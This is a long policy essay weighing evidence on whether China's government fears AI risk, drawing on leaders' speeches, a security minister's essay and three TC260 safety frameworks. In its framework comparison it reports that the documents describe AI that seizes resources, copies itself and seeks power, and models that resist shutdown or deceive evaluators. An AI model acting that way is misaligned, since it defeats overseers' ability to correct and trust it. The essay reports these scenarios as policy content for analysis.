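# Does Beijing Fear Harm from AI? The Evidence on Chinese Government Attitudes to AI Risk

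## The two claims about Beijing and how to test them

The United States and China lead the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An international limit on the technology would need both governments' support, so arguments about whether such a limit is possible often become arguments about what Beijing wants. The leaders of the party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs) deliberate in private, so analysts have to infer their attitude from speeches, official documents, regulations, spending and diplomacy.

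Two claims about Beijing's attitude to AI risk recur. The first is that China does not care about AI safety and will never hold back, so any restraint by other countries helps a rival. The second, made in reply, is that Beijing does not want to be harmed by AI either, and that other states can bargain with a government that fears harm.

### Who assumes that Beijing will not hold back

Politicians seldom accuse Beijing of indifference so directly. They usually state the consequence, that China will gain if the United States restrains AI. On 13 September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, told CNN's Jake Tapper that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI, as Murphy reported in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (2026). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China", according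 to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI laboratories to answer for what they create, but he too stressed staying ahead of China, as Qi noted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, holds a more careful version. He wants to slow frontier development, but in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* he limited the slowdown to the length of the American lead, beyond which "CCP-associated projects will pull ahead". He also urged Washington to seek an agreement with Beijing on international limits, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, a Russian-language summary of Washington Post reporting. He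 presumably thinks, then, that Chinese leaders are capable of restraint.

The argument against slowing down assumes that China is close enough behind to overtake during a pause, and that Beijing would be unwilling to pause as well. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, challenges the first premise in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. She points out that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. The claim that Beijing fears harm from AI bears on the second premise, and its truth doesn't depend on the size of the gap.

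Many people who doubt Beijing's restraint came to that view through beliefs about AI rather than by studying Chinese policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the attitude to three ideas that became popular in American policy circles: that human-level AI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. To someone who accepts all three, evidence about Chinese intentions matters little, because even a small chance that Beijing would keep racing looks too dangerous to accept. This helps explain why the assumption that Beijing won't hold back has survived much contrary evidence, but it doesn't make the assumption wrong.

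### Who says that Beijing has its own reasons for fear

The best-known source for the reply is Elon Musk. He flew to Beijing on 30 May 2023 and met the foreign minister, then the ministers for commerce and technology, and reportedly Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, according to MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk’s quiet, untweeted China trip* (2023). That July, in a live conversation on Twitter, Musk said he had warned senior leaders that a digital superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) could take power from the ruling party. He counted China as part of "team humanity", Dylan Butts reported in the South China Morning Post. Musk thought the leaders had taken the warning seriously because "no government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence", as TechSpot quoted him.

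This evidence is thin because Musk is the only witness who has described the exchange, and he admitted in the same conversation that he had "some vested interests in China", where Tesla has a large factory. Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman who took part, was not persuaded. Anna Edgerton reported that he asked whether China had ever played a constructive role in global institutions, and he expected the Party to use AI for repression.

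Later retellings added to the story. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, said in 2024 that Musk had drawn "a very strong reaction" and that China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later. CNBC's *China's AI balancing act* (2024) reported the anecdote without confirmation from the Chinese foreign ministry. The chronology counts against the implied link between Musk's warning and the regulations. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) dates China's first two AI regulations, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, to the year after September 2021. The Korea Times' *Musk says China detailed plans to regulate AI* (2023) reports that Musk himself said in June 2023 that officials had told him about their plans for new rules during the trip, so it is very unlikely that his warning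 prompted those plans.

Tegmark's argument does not depend on the anecdote. He told CNBC that even if the United States did not exist, the Chinese government would have an incentive not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a hypothetical system that matches people across most intellectual work), because it wants to stay in control. He later extended the argument to the United States, predicting in Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI* that Washington and Beijing would each independently impose national safety standards to keep their own authority. The argument is incomplete, because a government acts on such an incentive only if it believes that AGI can be built and would be beyond its control.

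More recent versions of this reply rest on Chinese policy instead of private conversations. Policymakers in China "have been preparing for some of the same risks" that worry American researchers, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). After the Trump–Xi summit of September 2026, Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued that Xi Jinping's self-interest in maintaining order creates a shrinking opportunity for cooperation. She added in The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that China is a poor excuse for inaction in Washington because its own AI regulations are burdensome. The same month, Chen (2026) gave a Chinese form of the reply in the Global Times' *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reporting experts' view that no winner of a race could escape the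 risks. Chen's article also attacks American policy, so it is weak evidence of what anyone in Beijing fears.

The newest testimony supports the opposite view. In early December 2026 Gao Wen, a computer scientist who advises the government on AI strategy, said that development comes first and that China should not accept limits on AI merely because of various fears. 72news.ru's *Китайские эксперты отвергли призывы Запада замедлить развитие ИИ* (2026) relayed the remark from the South China Morning Post. Gong Ke, who directs an institute for AI development strategy, compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety requirements have not stopped innovation.

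Gao's views do not fully support either side. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper on AGI which argued that, without sufficient countermeasures, the default result of a runaway intelligence explosion "will inevitably be catastrophic", as Sheehan recounts. Gao opposes a general slowdown, but in his remarks of December 2026 he made an exception for the systems most likely to cause a catastrophe. He would restrict those that can change their own goals or go beyond the limits their designers set. Someone can therefore fear AI without wanting to slow its development in general. People who make the charge against Beijing conflate fear with restraint, and those who reply to it often do too.

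Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American companies now discuss, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could "also feel the risks". If he is right, some of the calm in Chinese industry comes from having less advanced models, and it could fade as those models improve.

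### Three meanings of harm

"Beijing does not want to be harmed" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

One claim is that Beijing fears AI as a threat to regime security, meaning the Communist Party's hold on power. AI could spread forbidden political content, help opponents organise, or give private companies an influence over public opinion that the Party reserves for itself.

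*Harm to the public and the economy* includes lost jobs, fraud, leaks of personal data, damage to children's learning, emotional dependence on chatbots, and accidents in factories or hospitals. A government can worry about these harms for the sake of its citizens or because angry citizens are a political problem.

*Catastrophe* includes the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Loss of control* (失控) means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

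Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, who follow Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found all three kinds of concern in Framework 2.0, a non-binding catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures that Chinese standards bodies published in September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), they saw in the framework the Party's worries about controlling information and about work and education, as well as a worry that AI could escape human "and therefore the party's" control.

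The meanings overlap because a machine that nobody can control is also one that the Party cannot control, which is the point Musk says he made in Beijing. Even a ruler who cares only about his own power would have reason to fear such a machine if he thought it possible. But a government can worry about its hold on power without worrying about uncontrollable AI. A rule that makes chatbots refuse questions about banned political subjects is good evidence of concern for regime security, but it would exist whether or not its drafters had ever thought about runaway machines. A chatbot can comply with it perfectly and still help someone make a pathogen. Similarly, a programme to retrain displaced workers shows concern about unemployment but does not show what officials think about superintelligence.

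The fears can even lead to opposite policies. AI that strengthens surveillance and censorship serves regime security, so a Party anxious about its hold on power may want more of it, as Gallagher expected. Economic worry can also make AI more attractive, since Sheehan and Singer describe it as a possible help with deflation and an ageing population, two of China's most stubborn problems. Evidence that Beijing fears disorder therefore does not by itself show that Beijing wants less powerful AI.

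### One word for safety and security

These meanings are harder to separate in Chinese because one word, *anquan* (安全), covers both "safety", the absence of accidents, and "security", protection from enemies. In official use, security includes protection from threats to Party rule. An "AI *anquan*" policy may concern a model that misbehaves, a foreign hacker who steals it, or a user who asks it about a forbidden subject.

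Sheehan gives several cases in which an English reader could misread *anquan*. For years senior leaders repeated a formula about ensuring that AI is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". The context suggested that this meant national security and China's sovereign control over its own technology, though it sounds like a commitment to keep machines under human direction. China's early AI regulations required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations of their algorithms, mainly to stop the spread of politically sensitive content, but also to give some protection to citizens' economic and social rights. Scholars and advisers also like to quote an old Party saying that treats *anquan* as a reason to go faster, because failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

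The surrounding text often shows what officials mean by *anquan* in a way that counting uses of the word cannot. In July 2024 a Party decision called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. Sheehan worked out the likely meaning from the neighbouring clauses, which dealt with food and drug safety, disaster relief and biosecurity, while a separate section dealt with online content. He concluded that the drafters had in mind large-scale threats to public safety, though which threats remained unclear.

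### Who decides

Several organisations speak for China on AI, and they differ in rank, task and audience.

| Body | Part in AI policy | What its output is best evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping and the Politburo, the Party's top leadership | Set priorities and decide how far risk may hold back growth | The ranking of safety against other goals |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates online services, data and AI | What the state will force companies to do |
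| TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | Writes technical standards and the AI safety frameworks under CAC guidance | What regulators and their experts are considering |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, with its think tank CAICT | Promotes the AI industry; CAICT studies and tests AI products | How officials fit safety into industrial growth |
| Ministry of State Security | Runs intelligence and counter-intelligence | Fears of foreign rivals, espionage and subversion |
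| Foreign Ministry | Negotiates with other states and answers them in public | The position Beijing wants foreigners to hear |

Power is concentrated at the top, but much of the detail of policy comes from below. Sheehan describes several parts of the state competing to lead on AI governance, and he notes that Chinese academics influence policy more than their American counterparts do, partly because they fill the government's advisory committees. The leadership can also adopt wording that first appeared in a minor document. In 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry asked that AI always remain under human control. Sheehan treats that as soft law from a single ministry, which did not necessarily reflect the leadership's views. Two years later Xi put nearly the same words into his own initiative on global AI governance, making them a principle of the leadership.

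Audience matters as much as rank. On 14 September 2026, during the dispute over American calls to slow down, the Foreign Ministry's spokesman complained of "fearmongering". The same day, TC260 released a new framework, drafted under the CAC's guidance, which listed a tendency towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones. The Straits Times reported both in *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. Quoting only one of them would make Beijing look either dismissive or alarmed.

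### Why acts weigh more than words

A government that says it takes AI risk seriously may mean it, but it may also want a seat at international negotiations, a good name among poorer countries, or an argument against a rival. Sheehan considers this problem in the case of the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on frontier AI risks that China signed with the United States, the European Union and others at a British summit in 2023. The declaration imposed no new requirements, and Chinese officials had long feared exclusion from international rule-making, so Beijing had good reason to sign whether or not it shared the concerns in the text.

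A costly signal is an act that a government would be unlikely to take unless it held the attitude the act suggests, so it is harder to explain away. One example would be delaying the release of a leading Chinese model until it passed a test for dangerous capabilities, because China would lose money and time in a race that its leaders badly want to win.

An example shows how much a speech about the dangers of AI might change an observer's estimate. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose the observer starts at 50% that the Chinese government is seriously concerned about AI risk, and that a concerned government is 90% likely to give such a speech and an unconcerned one 70% likely. Among 200 imaginary governments, half of them concerned, 90 concerned and 70 unconcerned governments would give the speech. Of those 160, about 56% are concerned, so the speech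 raises the observer's estimate by about six percentage points.

An act that requires a sacrifice might be 60% likely if the government is concerned and 15% likely if it is not. Out of 100 concerned governments and 100 unconcerned ones, 60 and 15 would take the step, so 60 of the 75 that took it would be concerned. Seeing the act therefore raises the estimate from 50% to 80%.

The ratio between the two likelihoods determines how far the evidence should move the estimate. That ratio is 90 to 70, or about 1.3, for the speech and 60 to 15, or 4, for the costly act. It would take six such speeches to move the estimate as far as one costly act, and only if each speech were independent of the others. Official speeches are far from independent because they repeat approved phrases, so the tenth repetition adds very little to the first.

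On the same numbers, the estimated chance that a government is concerned would fall to 25% if it never gave the speech, because nearly every concerned government would have given it. The estimate would fall to 32% if the observer looked for the act that required a sacrifice and did not find it. So a sceptic can fairly ask what Beijing has given up, although 40 of the 100 concerned governments in the example would have no such act to point to.

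The likelihoods also have to be about the specific harm in question. Censorship rules for chatbots are costly for Chinese companies, but suppose the Party would be 90% likely to impose them whether or not it feared losing control of AI. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so an observer who began at 50% on whether Beijing fears loss of control would still be at 50% after reading the rules, even if the rules were very strict and gave strong evidence that the Party fears losing power.

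## What Chinese leaders have said about AI risk

How much a leader's statement reveals depends on who was listening, which harm the speaker meant and whether the leadership had said the same thing before.

### From the third plenum to January 2026

The July 2024 decision on overseeing AI *anquan* came from the third plenum, a meeting of the few hundred senior Party members on the Central Committee. Such decisions assign work to ministries and provinces, so the main audience was the party-state itself.

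In an article titled "Is Xi Jinping an AI Doomer?", The Economist called the decision Xi's "clearest signal yet that he takes the doomers' concerns seriously". Doomers are people who expect advanced AI to cause a catastrophe. The quotation appears in the April 2026 edition of *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI. The magazine pointed out that the decision listed AI risks beside biohazards and natural disasters. Sheehan reads the same passage as a reference to large-scale threats of an unspecified kind, which is a safer interpretation. The passage suggests that the drafters thought AI could cause a disaster, but they may equally have been thinking of a failed power grid, an engineered disease or a machine that nobody could stop.

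Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told foreign politicians and executives at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025 that "reckless competition" among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an expression for a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He wanted rules made under the United Nations, through a process open to all countries, to keep AI from becoming a "Pandora's Box". In the lines that MIRI quotes, Ding does not explain what the danger is. A UN process would also suit Beijing even if nobody there feared AI.

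In April 2025, Xi led a Politburo study session on AI. At these closed meetings an expert lectures the Party's top two dozen officials, and outsiders see only a summary. Xi told his colleagues that AI brought unprecedented opportunities as well as unprecedented risks and challenges, according to Zhang Xin (张欣) in *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, a Global Times commentary on keeping the initiative in AI governance. Zhang's own examples of the risks include biased algorithms, leaked data, lost jobs and technology that escapes control, but the sentence from Xi contains no examples. Xi also told officials to improve the regulation of AI and to "firmly retain the initiative" in its development and governance, as translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. Because the instruction combines regulation with competition, it shows that Xi wanted AI regulated but not which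 harm worried him.

Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking leader, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The conference is the country's main annual AI event and brings foreign officials and scientists together with Chinese companies. Li said that humanity should always control AI and acknowledged that its risks were "drawing widespread attention". Staff of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, heard the speech and judged its main messages very similar to those of his speech a year earlier (*Special Edition*, 2025). The official summary therefore adds little to the 2024 speech as evidence of China's position, though Li explored some of the topics further in remarks that the government did not publish.

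In January 2026, Xi "sounded the alarm" at a Politburo study session on future technologies, according to Rebecca Arcesati, who leads research on Chinese science and technology at the Mercator Institute for China Studies. Her comment appears in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford University project. Xi was discussing future technologies in general, so it's hard to know how much of the alarm concerned AI. The audience still matters, because he raised the subject with his own colleagues six months before he raised it with foreigners.

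### Xi's speech of July 2026

On 17 July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference for the first time, according to the German broadcaster DW. Visiting heads of state and government and the heads of international organisations were also there (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Arcesati points out that Xi gave his most substantial earlier speeches on AI at Politburo sessions. This time the government published the full text of his speech, so readers can see each warning in context.

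Near the beginning of the official English version, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he put four questions "posed by our times":

- How can people get along with thinking machines?
- How can they ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions?
- How can governance adapt to the ethical challenges that technology creates?
- How can everyone benefit from AI when the divide keeps widening?

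The second question again uses *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security". The official translation has "security", while *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a machine translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism, has "safety". Xi could have been asking about an algorithm that makes dangerous mistakes, an enemy who tampers with it, or both. The fourth question concerns unequal access to AI, which is a reason to spread the technology faster.

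Chinese institutions soon treated Xi's questions as doctrine. According to Fudan University, Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University, told state television that researchers everywhere should focus on exactly these questions. On 4 November People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, quoted them in a commentary about cybersecurity, a much narrower subject than living with thinking machines. This suggests that officials and commentators can freely fit Xi's wording to their own concerns.

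Xi then made four recommendations. In the second, he asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) of AI. In official usage, inherent risks lie in the technology itself, while secondary risks follow from its effects on society. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that governments could prevent malicious use and keep AI "always under human control". In the next sentence, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others, a complaint Beijing often makes about American restrictions on technology.

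The reference to loss of control comes near the end. Xi said that because AI was advancing at "a staggering speed", governments had to make their oversight precise and effective and "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He did not describe a scenario or say who might lose control of what.

Xi was far more specific about what China would offer other countries. It would give developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years, open AI application centres with six international groupings and give 30 countries the use of a weather-warning system. The safety passages contain no budget or deadline, and they do not specify a level of danger at which anyone should stop building AI. Xi said that China's rules were meant to let the "fine steed of AI" gallop "with both speed and stability". China's ambassador to the United Nations had used a similar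 image in 2023, when he warned against a "runaway wild horse". Both wanted AI kept under control, but Xi made it clear that he also wanted it to develop quickly.

A government that had no fear of AI and wanted influence in poorer countries could have given most of the speech. But it could have offered training and weather forecasts without warning about loss of control. The warning is therefore better evidence of whether Beijing fears AI than the rest of the text, unless Xi had another reason to include it.

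### What "loss of control" meant

Arcesati calls the July speech Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically in connection with AI. She notes that "controllable" (可控), the word used in older official phrases, can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" (失控) is harder to read in those ways, and she thinks it probably means AI systems that misbehave.

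Arcesati nevertheless doubts that the speech shows concern about alignment as AI safety researchers understand it. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people intend. Many researchers fear that a very capable system with the wrong goals would deceive its makers or resist correction. She sees one hint of a similar worry in the phrase "inherent risks", which could refer to flaws in a model's design. But she also points to an essay that the Party's top theory journal published the day before the speech. Taken at face value, it suggests a wider idea of human control, which includes preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. In that sense, people who let a chatbot do all their thinking have lost some control even if the chatbot never disobeys them.

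The distinction affects what Beijing might agree to. If it blames loss of control on poor engineering or weak supervision, it can hope to prevent such failures with monitoring, early warning and emergency plans, the measures Xi requested. It would have a reason not to build a superhuman system if it thought nobody knew how to align one. The speech fits the first belief well and gives hardly any evidence that Beijing holds the second.

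Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group attaches more importance to the change in emphasis. She writes in the DigiChina collection that safety used to come at the bottom of leaders' remarks on AI. Xi gave it a prominent place in July, and had discussed it at more length a few days earlier at a national science and technology conference. Lu attributes the change to the progress of Chinese models. While they lagged, in her view, officials considered the safety of general-purpose models a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. Eric Xu's remark that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could feel the risks fits this explanation.

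Lu also says that if Beijing wants to lead the world on AI, it has to show that it shares the worries of foreign scientists and governments. Chinese leaders would therefore talk more about safety as the country's models improved, even if their private fears stayed the same. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks Xi addressed his lines about cultural diversity and national uniqueness to developing countries, not to the policymakers in Washington who dismiss such language.

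Kendra Schaefer, who follows technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, expected the speech to lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what Chinese providers could release. Such rules would be stronger evidence of concern about AI risk than the speech, because they would constrain China's own companies.

The phrase was new for Xi, but other parts of the state had already used the idea. Sheehan and Singer had already found growing concern about loss of control in the 2025 standards roadmap. The idea seems to have spread from technical documents to the top leader, as the demand for human control of AI had a few years earlier. This makes it less likely that Xi's speechwriters borrowed the phrase only to please foreigners.

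State media have also used the risk of losing control of AI to argue for giving China more access to the technology. In September 2026, after Amodei called for a slowdown and for continued restrictions on China, the Global Times argued that excluding China from AI innovation would increase the "risks of loss of control", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. A simple count of official warnings about loss of control would include this polemical editorial.

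### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay in a magazine run by the CAC, China's internet regulator. Bloomberg's report, carried by The Business Times as *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, called it one of Beijing's most detailed warnings yet about AI. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had published his own essay the day before, but Chen did not mention the American calls for a slowdown, and Bloomberg saw no sign that the timing was coordinated.

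Chen listed six risks. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) gives an official English account of them, and HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, a Hong Kong news report, quotes much of the original Chinese text.

| Risk | What Chen described | Where the danger comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts that spread rumours and stir up hostility | "Hostile forces" and other malicious people |
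| Cyberattack | Rapid discovery of software flaws and automated attacks on critical infrastructure | Some states and organisations with advanced AI |
| Espionage and leaks | AI-assisted collection of state data, trade secrets and personal information | Foreign intelligence agencies, and Chinese users who put sensitive material into foreign products |
| Technological monopoly | Trade blacklists, technical controls and closed systems that hold back other countries | Governments of countries that lead in AI |
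| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, misuse of personal information and unclear responsibility for automated decisions | AI systems, the people who run them and laws that lag behind |
| Warfare | More precise sensing, judgement and strikes, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran | Armed forces with better algorithms |

The threat to the regime comes first. Chen wrote that enemies' use of generative AI directly endangered China's "political, institutional and ideological security". *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) describes this more plainly as a threat to the security of the political regime. In keeping with this fear, Chen's first remedy was for the Party to lead AI governance and keep its control of the internet and data, according to the Taiwanese report *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」* (聯合新聞網). The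 essay is about as clear as an official text can be in showing that Beijing worries about regime security.

Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, when discussing cyberattacks. He thought they marked a new stage in which the search for software flaws becomes an industry, attack and defence run automatically, and AI is used against AI. He wrote that some countries and organisations could already find flaws in bulk and link them into complex attacks on China's critical infrastructure. Here Chen fears what China's rivals could do with AI that works as they intend. That fear would ease if the United States slowed its AI development but grow if China slowed its own.

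Chen's complaint about monopoly is even further from a wish for restraint. He accused unnamed countries of using national security as a pretext to keep technology from others. *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, an article in Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper, 联合早报, interpreted this as a criticism of the United States. The harm here is that China gets too little advanced AI, so this risk, one of the six he listed, is not a reason for caution.

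According to JRJ, a Chinese finance site, Chen also warned that open-source AI agents, such as the one nicknamed "lobster" that became a craze in the first half of 2026, could let outsiders take over a user's device or steal information. He was describing a security hole that people could exploit. He came closest to describing a fault in AI itself when he discussed opaque algorithms and automated decisions, where he worried about bias and about who would be responsible. None of the six risks is that an AI system might escape human control.

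That omission is weaker evidence of the leadership's views than it may seem. Chen runs the intelligence service, so his job is to find enemies, and he had written about military AI in the Party's theory journal in April, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026). Other officials listed different risks. On 1 September Wang Lihong, an official of the CAC, presented five AI security risks at a press conference. The Chinese news site Jiemian (界面) tagged its report, *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), with "agents" and "loss of control", among other terms. Tags are a poor guide to what she said, but they suggest that the regulator was discussing a danger that Chen left out.

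Chen's other remedies included a platform to monitor AI risks and faster work on specific AI laws. He also wanted more research into chips and basic software, which would help China build stronger AI. In Cowhig's translation, Chen said Xi's policy treats innovation as "the primary driving force" and security as "the baseline requirement".

### The trouble with collecting quotations

Advocates of international agreement often respond to the claim that China is indifferent to AI risk by listing quotations. MIRI's memo is a good test of this method because it has two editions. The April edition has eleven entries. In July, MIRI removed The Economist's judgement of Xi and added two entries, one on his Shanghai speech and one on a panel of Chinese scholars with the American senator Bernie Sanders.

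Seven of the twelve entries in MIRI's July edition cover Chinese leaders, diplomats, or statements that the government issued or signed. The other five cover academics and the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Only these five mention human extinction or "existential risks". The officials talk about keeping control, making rules and working through the United Nations. The warning about extinction came from Yi Zeng, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, not the government. His opinion is evidence of the advice that leaders receive rather than of what they believe.

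MIRI quoted Xi accurately but selectively. It cut a few words from his sentence about loss of control without changing the meaning. It also quoted his call to keep AI "always under human control" but left out the next sentence, which cautioned against overstretching national security, and his remark about a galloping horse. MIRI introduced the quotation by saying Xi warned that AI "could escape human control", which is more definite than anything he said.

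Neither edition mentions the Politburo sessions of April 2025 and January 2026, although what Xi tells his own officials should count for more than what Ding told an audience in Davos. Both editions also make a small factual error by dating the safety association's founding to June 2025. Concordia AI records its introduction at a summit in France in February 2025.

MIRI wants a worldwide halt and needs people to believe that China might join one, so it has a motive to look for encouraging statements. Its method would be a problem even without that motive, because Chinese officials talk about AI constantly, and a determined collector could find a dozen encouraging remarks whether or not the leadership was seriously worried. Such a list is therefore very weak evidence that the leadership is worried.

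Someone who wanted to show that Chinese leaders are unconcerned about AI risk could just as easily fill a memo with genuine quotations from the same summer. It might start with the Foreign Ministry's complaint about "fearmongering", which WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported in full, then add Chen's comments on foreign monopolies and Xi's remark about the speed of his horse. MIRI's list does disprove the claim that Chinese leaders never speak of losing control of AI, since one clear example is enough. Judging how much that danger matters to them requires reading the passages that both collections would leave out.

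## Three official safety frameworks compared

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it in September 2025 and September 2026. Each version covers AI risk at much greater length than a leader's speech, which gives it a few sentences. Comparing the versions shows which dangers the drafters added, moved or described more urgently.

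### How TC260 writes a framework and what force it has

TC260 belongs to China's national standards administration, but it drafts the frameworks under the guidance of the CAC, the internet regulator. For the 2026 version it brought in research institutes and companies, according to the release notice on the state news agency's website (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). The two contributors named in the notice, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre, both belong to the CAC. Leading companies also helped to draft the 2025 version, according to Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025). The frameworks are therefore good evidence of what regulators, their experts and the industry could agree to publish, but weaker evidence of what the Politburo thinks.

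TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026, during China's annual cybersecurity publicity week. It had released Framework 2.0 during the same event in 2025, on 15 September, and Framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024. This annual schedule could explain the timing, although Beijing may have prepared the document for Xi's meeting with Trump in Washington shortly afterwards. Asked about American warnings on 15 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun cited Framework 3.0 as part of China's efforts to keep AI safe, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The framework also includes a full English version, so its drafters clearly expected foreign readers.

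None of the three versions is law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that Framework 3.0 is a guideline regulators can use as a benchmark when supervising companies. 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) carried the interview, in which Wen also predicted that companies that followed the guidance would win more trust from customers. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, classes the first version as aimed mainly at the private sector.

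The changes between versions of the frameworks are better evidence of whether the government is worried than the frameworks' existence. Even an unworried government can easily publish a voluntary guideline, but a committee that only wanted to look responsible would not have needed to revise the 2024 text.

### Loss of control in 2024, 2025 and 2026

| Version | What it contains on loss of control | Main changes elsewhere |
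|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control | First official list of inherent and application risks |
| 2.0 (2025) | The same danger, now following a sudden "leap" in intelligence, and a principle of preventing loss of control | More on secondary risks such as job losses, and on abuse of open models |
| 3.0 (2026) | Recursive self-improvement as a trend already visible, and models that resist shutdown or deceive evaluators | Separate categories for AI agents and robots, and an appendix on managing agents |

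Framework 1.0 says nobody can rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, replicates itself, develops self-awareness and seeks power, The Straits Times reports. The English text, which a European standards project republished as SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), lists this scenario last in a group of ethical risks, after discrimination and changes to the traditional social order. That placement suggests a distant, almost philosophical concern, but Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, noted at the time that the framework gave "substantial treatment" to frontier risks.

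A year later the drafters added a possible cause to the scenario. AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. This matters for policy because regulators can respond to gradual progress by watching each new model and tightening the rules, but a leap might leave them no time to do so.

Framework 2.0 also made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" one of its governing principles. According to The Straits Times, an expert interpretation later published on the CAC's website explained that this principle was meant to guard against loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival and development, and referred to a possible scenario of "AI breaking loose". An expert commentary does not commit the regulator to anything, but the CAC chose to publish this one. Its language is much closer to that of Western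 AI safety researchers than anything in the leaders' speeches.

Sheehan and Singer saw growing concern in Framework 2.0 about both loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. An analyst interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* was more cautious. The analyst said AI safety had risen on Beijing's agenda before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, citing Framework 2.0 as an example, but thought the government had at that point "put it on the table" without deciding what it believed. The analyst attributed the rise mainly to progress in the technology, and partly to groups inside China that had promoted the issue until leaders took some notice.

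The 2024 and 2025 versions of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* described loss of control as something that might happen in the future. The preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI has already begun to show a self-accelerating trend, in which models and algorithms recursively learn, optimise and improve themselves. It adds that the question of whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control calls for attention and vigilance.

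People who expect an intelligence explosion worry most about recursive self-improvement, because each improvement could make the next one faster. TC260 thus accepts one of the main premises behind American calls to slow down, but draws a much weaker conclusion, since attention and vigilance do not require a developer to stop anything.

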